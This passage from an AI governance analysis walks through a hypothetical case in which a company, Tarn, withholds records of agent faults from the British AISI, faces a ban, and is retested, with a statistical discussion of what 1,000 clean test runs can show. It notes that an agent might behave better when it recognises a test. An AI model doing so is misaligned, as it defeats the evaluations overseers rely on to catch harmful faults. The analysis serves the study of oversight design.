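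| 18 April | AISI asks for records of internal use. Tarn refuses. | The authority demands the records within five working days. |
| 25 April | Tarn adds a monitoring tool and tells AISI that the problem is solved. | The records show two similar incidents in March. The authority bans the agent version in Britain until Tarn fixes the fault. |
| 3 May | Tarn releases both versions. | Tarn releases the question-answering version in Britain and both versions in the United States. |
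| 10 May | | A tribunal upholds the ban but cancels an order to retrain the model, because better monitoring might be enough. |
| 24 May | | AISI tests the improved agent 1,000 times and does not see the fault. |
| 30 May | | The authority lifts the ban, and Tarn releases the agent in Britain with a public declaration. |

Under voluntary access, AISI finds the fault but cannot learn that it has already occurred inside the company. Tarn's managers may honestly believe that the monitoring tool works. They also have customers waiting, and nobody can require them to let AISI check. A more cautious company might have chosen to share the records and delay the release.

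Under the statutory system, a named executive signs Tarn's reply to the demand for records, which makes it riskier to leave out the March incidents. The ban covers only the agent, so most British customers get the model on time. The others wait 27 days, a delay that would have been unnecessary if the fault had turned out to be a quirk of the test.

The final test also cannot rule out the fault. If a fault does not appear in 1,000 independent runs, testers can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 0.3%. At 100,000 tasks a day, a rate just below that would mean almost 300 failures a day. The calculation assumes that the test resembles real work and that the agent does not behave better because it recognises a test. The authority therefore requires Tarn to keep monitoring the agent and report any recurrence within three days.

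The British ban does not affect the American release. Between 3 and 30 May, someone in the United States could use the agent to break into a British company. If the White House had asked Tarn in March to keep the model from British testers, Tarn would have had to choose between breaking British law and defying its own government. In that case, the authority could have accepted American test results, as the Tony Blair Institute paper suggests for countries that signed the Bletchley declaration, but it might never have seen the records of the two incidents in March.
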